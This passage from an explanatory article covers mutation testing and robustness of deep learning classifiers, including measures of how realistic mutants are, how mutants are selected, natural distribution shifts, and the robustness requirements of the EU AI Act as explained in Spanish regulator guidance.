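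The curve also has to be fitted separately for each network. A mutation score of 80% corresponded to 80% of the faults for a network that classifies clothing, but to only 20% for one that reads house numbers. And the procedure assumes that the test data resemble the training data, because it takes its list of faults from the training data. If all the training photographs were taken by day, it can't predict whether a test set will reveal that the model fails at night.

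### How closely mutants resemble real faults

*TEASMA* counts the model's mistakes as faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, the comparison of retrained and edited mutants mentioned earlier, instead uses 86 real faults, which are errors that developers made in training programs or data. The researchers chose them from 221 faults in four public collections, keeping those they could still run and compare with a corrected version. Most were in training programs, and many of these involved an unsuitable activation function, loss function or setting such as the learning rate.

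For each fault, the researchers trained the corrected model, the faulty model and every retrained mutant of the corrected model five times. They then estimated the killing probability of each test input $t$, which is the share of runs in which the corrected model gets it right and the other model gets it wrong. With $p_M(t)$ for the mutant and $p_F(t)$ for the real fault, they calculated two measures of realism:

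$$\text{coupling} = \frac{\sum_t \min(p_M(t), p_F(t))}{\sum_t p_M(t)} \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_t \min(p_M(t), p_F(t))}{\sum_t \max(p_M(t), p_F(t))}$$

Coupling is high if the inputs that kill the mutant also expose the fault. Overlap is high only if the reverse is true as well. Here is an example with three test inputs:

| Input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
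| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The coupling is 0.8/1.0, or 80%, and the overlap is 0.8/2.2, or 36%. Tests that kill this mutant usually expose the fault too, but the mutant provides no information about the failure on the third input.

The real results show the same pattern. For most operators that change the data or program before training, the median coupling was between 50% and 60%, but the median overlap was only about 15% to 25%. Operators that edit a trained model scored lower on both measures, and their median overlap was below 20%. Retrained mutants had the highest or joint-highest median overlap in 64 of the 86 cases. For faults in the training data, the overlap was below 40%.

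Both measures depend on how severe the fault is, which makes the comparison between retrained and edited mutants harder to interpret. If a faulty model gets every input wrong in every run, every mutant has a coupling of 100%, however little it resembles the fault. Overlap, by contrast, is always low between a mild mutant and a severe fault. If the fault makes half of the predictions wrong and the mutant makes a tenth wrong, the overlap is at most 20%.

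The tool discarded edited mutants that fell below its default quality threshold of 0.9, so only mild ones remained. Retrained mutants were excluded only if almost every input would kill them. Some of the retrained mutants' advantage may therefore come from greater damage to the model rather than from imitating the causes of real faults. Comparing mutants of equal accuracy would settle this.

Some faults had no counterpart among the mutants. In one case with 20 training examples, every retrained mutant reached perfect accuracy, while the model with the real fault stayed at about 60%.

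These results limit what a developer can infer from mutants of a model. A classifier whose predictions don't change with 5% label errors tolerates that kind of error, but it may tolerate real data faults much less well, because they mostly affect other inputs or affect them to a different extent.

### Choosing better mutants

If most mutants are unrealistic, a tester could try to keep only the good ones. Ahmed and Makedonski, with two colleagues, followed up the realism study in 2026 by grading retrained mutants on two qualities. Realism is the overlap defined above. Resistance measures how hard a mutant is to kill:

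$$\text{resistance} = (1 - S)(1 - G)$$

Here $S$ is the average probability that a test input kills the mutant, and $G$ is the average share of all mutants killed by the inputs that kill this one. If $S$ is 10% and $G$ is 40%, the mutant's resistance is (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54. A mutant has high resistance if few inputs kill it and those inputs kill few other mutants.

Hard-to-kill mutants were no more realistic than others. In two of the three fault collections used for this comparison, the mutants were spread almost evenly over the four combinations of high and low realism and high and low resistance to being killed. In the third, 19% were above the median on both measures.

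Ahmed and Makedonski grouped similar operator settings, such as deleting 5% to 15% of the data, into 123 families. They kept the 51 families in which at least a quarter of the mutants were above the median in both resistance and realism. They then tested this selection on a fourth collection of faults, which they had not used to make it. The selection reduced the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, while the median resistance and realism hardly changed.

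The selection saves computing time but does little to improve quality. Discarding 55.6% of the mutants at random would save as much time and would also leave the medians about the same. The selection raised the share of mutants above the median on both qualities only from 22.1% to 26.6%, and it discarded almost half of these mutants, reducing their number from about 1,090 to about 580.

Some of the selected settings are also hard to explain. The rule keeps mutants that unbalance the data by up to 5% or by 30% to 70%, but drops those in between. This gap looks more like chance than a property of real faults, but checking that would require more collections of faults.

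### From artificial damage to natural changes

Changes to inputs are realistic when they resemble the variation that occurs in use. Adding noise to a photograph of a chair is easy, but users may instead photograph a chair from above or own a kind of chair that is missing from the training data. Researchers call such differences natural distribution shifts.

Natural shifts in data can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy even when they are too subtle to identify. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new, unaltered images.

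In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues asked whether classifiers that withstand artificial changes also withstand natural ones. They compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They measured each model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy on the shifted images minus the accuracy expected from its score on ordinary images. They subtracted the expected accuracy because a better model tends to do better on every kind of image, which would make a simple comparison of accuracies misleading.

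In an invented example, models with 76% accuracy on ordinary photographs usually get 40% on noisy ones and 63% on a newly collected test set. A model trained on noisy images also gets 76% on ordinary photographs and 63% on the new test set, but it gets 55% on noisy photographs. Its effective robustness is 15 points for noise and zero for the new test set.

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over to natural shifts very little or not at all. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but didn't close the performance gap.

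Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2021 using four new collections of natural shifts, which included blurry photographs, artistic renditions and shop fronts from different countries. They found that larger models and artificially altered training images could help, mostly when the shift affected texture or other fine detail. These methods didn't help with differences between countries, and no method helped with every kind of shift.

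The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Testing a model on artificial blur should help a developer predict how it handles real blur, because both remove fine detail, but the test has no obvious connection with whether the model recognizes a shop front in another country. Similarly, testing a text classifier with random typos may help predict how it handles careless typing, but not new slang.

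Robustness in use is harder to infer from artificial changes for newer models, because their training data may already include the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C. A model that handles those corruptions could still fail when it meets an unfamiliar change in use.

Developers can check with moderate effort whether fewer changed predictions indicate greater robustness for their own classifier. They can collect and label a few hundred inputs from where people will use the classifier, then see whether the candidate whose predictions change least under the mutants also makes the fewest mistakes on those inputs. If it doesn't, the mutants aren't testing the kind of robustness the classifier needs in use.

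### Robustness of what, to what

A single rate of changed predictions does not specify what must stay stable or which changes it must withstand. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) call these the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what". They argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, so the same model can be robust in one setting and fragile in another.

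Which predictions have to stay stable depends on which mistakes matter. For example, if a filter that selects videos for children wrongly removes a harmless video, little is lost, but if it lets a harmful one through, a child may see it. Suppose two such filters each change their answer for 5% of slightly altered videos. If the first only changes answers from "harmless" to "harmful" and the second only from "harmful" to "harmless", the first is much safer, although both have the same prediction-change rate. Similarly, a shop may prefer a shoplifting detector that raises some false alarms to one that misses thefts.

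Which input changes matter depends on where people use the system. A model that reads medical scans may need to work with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. Attacks are a serious concern for self-driving cars but much less so for models that forecast the spread of a virus.

Tamponi and colleagues say that the use, the data and the model should guide the choice of tests. The first two are convincing, but the third is riskier. A network's design can suggest where to look for failures, as when a language model's tokenizer makes typos a likely problem. But the weather a car drives through doesn't depend on its software, and a developer who tailors the changes to the model could end up testing only changes that the model handles correctly.

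They also criticize general definitions of robustness. An international report on testing neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No classifier can literally do this, since an image can be so dark that it contains no information.

### What European law requires

The definition of robustness has legal consequences because Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires robustness, though only of high-risk systems. These include software that grades students or helps decide who gets credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and toys. A text classifier that sorts job applications would normally be covered too, but a hobbyist's digit classifier is not.

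Spain's agency for supervising AI, AESIA (2025), reproduces the article in a guide for companies. Its main provisions are:

- High-risk systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life.
- The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness.
- The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it.
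- Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from contact with people or other systems.
- Where appropriate, developers must take measures against attackers who tamper with the training data, with pre-trained parts of the model or with the inputs.

The last provision covers changes to data, models and inputs, much as mutation testing does, but it is about deliberate attacks. Article 15 does not mention mutants or specify a mutation operator, a severity or an acceptable share of changed predictions. The requirement to publish figures in the instructions mentions accuracy but not robustness.

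Tamponi and colleagues call the article vague for this reason. The lawmakers left the details to technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The most relevant is prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, which was still a draft awaiting formal adoption when AESIA last revised its guide on 10 December 2025.

Companies also have more time than the original law gave them. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, an amendment of July 2026 moved the starting dates:

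| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also lets the Commission limit some requirements, including those of Article 15, for products whose own safety rules already offer at least as much protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements.

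In the meantime, AESIA's guide offers practical advice, which isn't legally binding. It tells developers to choose their own measures and thresholds according to the system's purpose and risks, then run experiments and improve the system until it meets them. One of its examples is in effect a test with input mutants. A classifier sorts complaints into true and false ones, and its developer wants to be sure that single keywords don't decide the result:

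1. Select equal numbers of true and false complaints.
2. Make new versions of each by randomly changing 5% of the words, using a general list of Spanish words.
3. Compare the classifier's behavior on the new versions and the originals.

This is a sensible start, but random changes are an inefficient way to find decisive keywords. If a complaint contains one such word, each new version has a 5% chance of changing it, so 20 versions have only a 64% chance of changing it at least once. Deleting or replacing each word in turn would be more reliable.

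The example doesn't say how many predictions may change, and a fixed limit wouldn't be enough. A classifier that labels every complaint "false" would meet the limit because its predictions never change, but it would dismiss every true complaint, a mistake the guide describes as especially serious. A useful requirement would limit how often the system dismisses true complaints, both in their original wording and after realistic changes to it.
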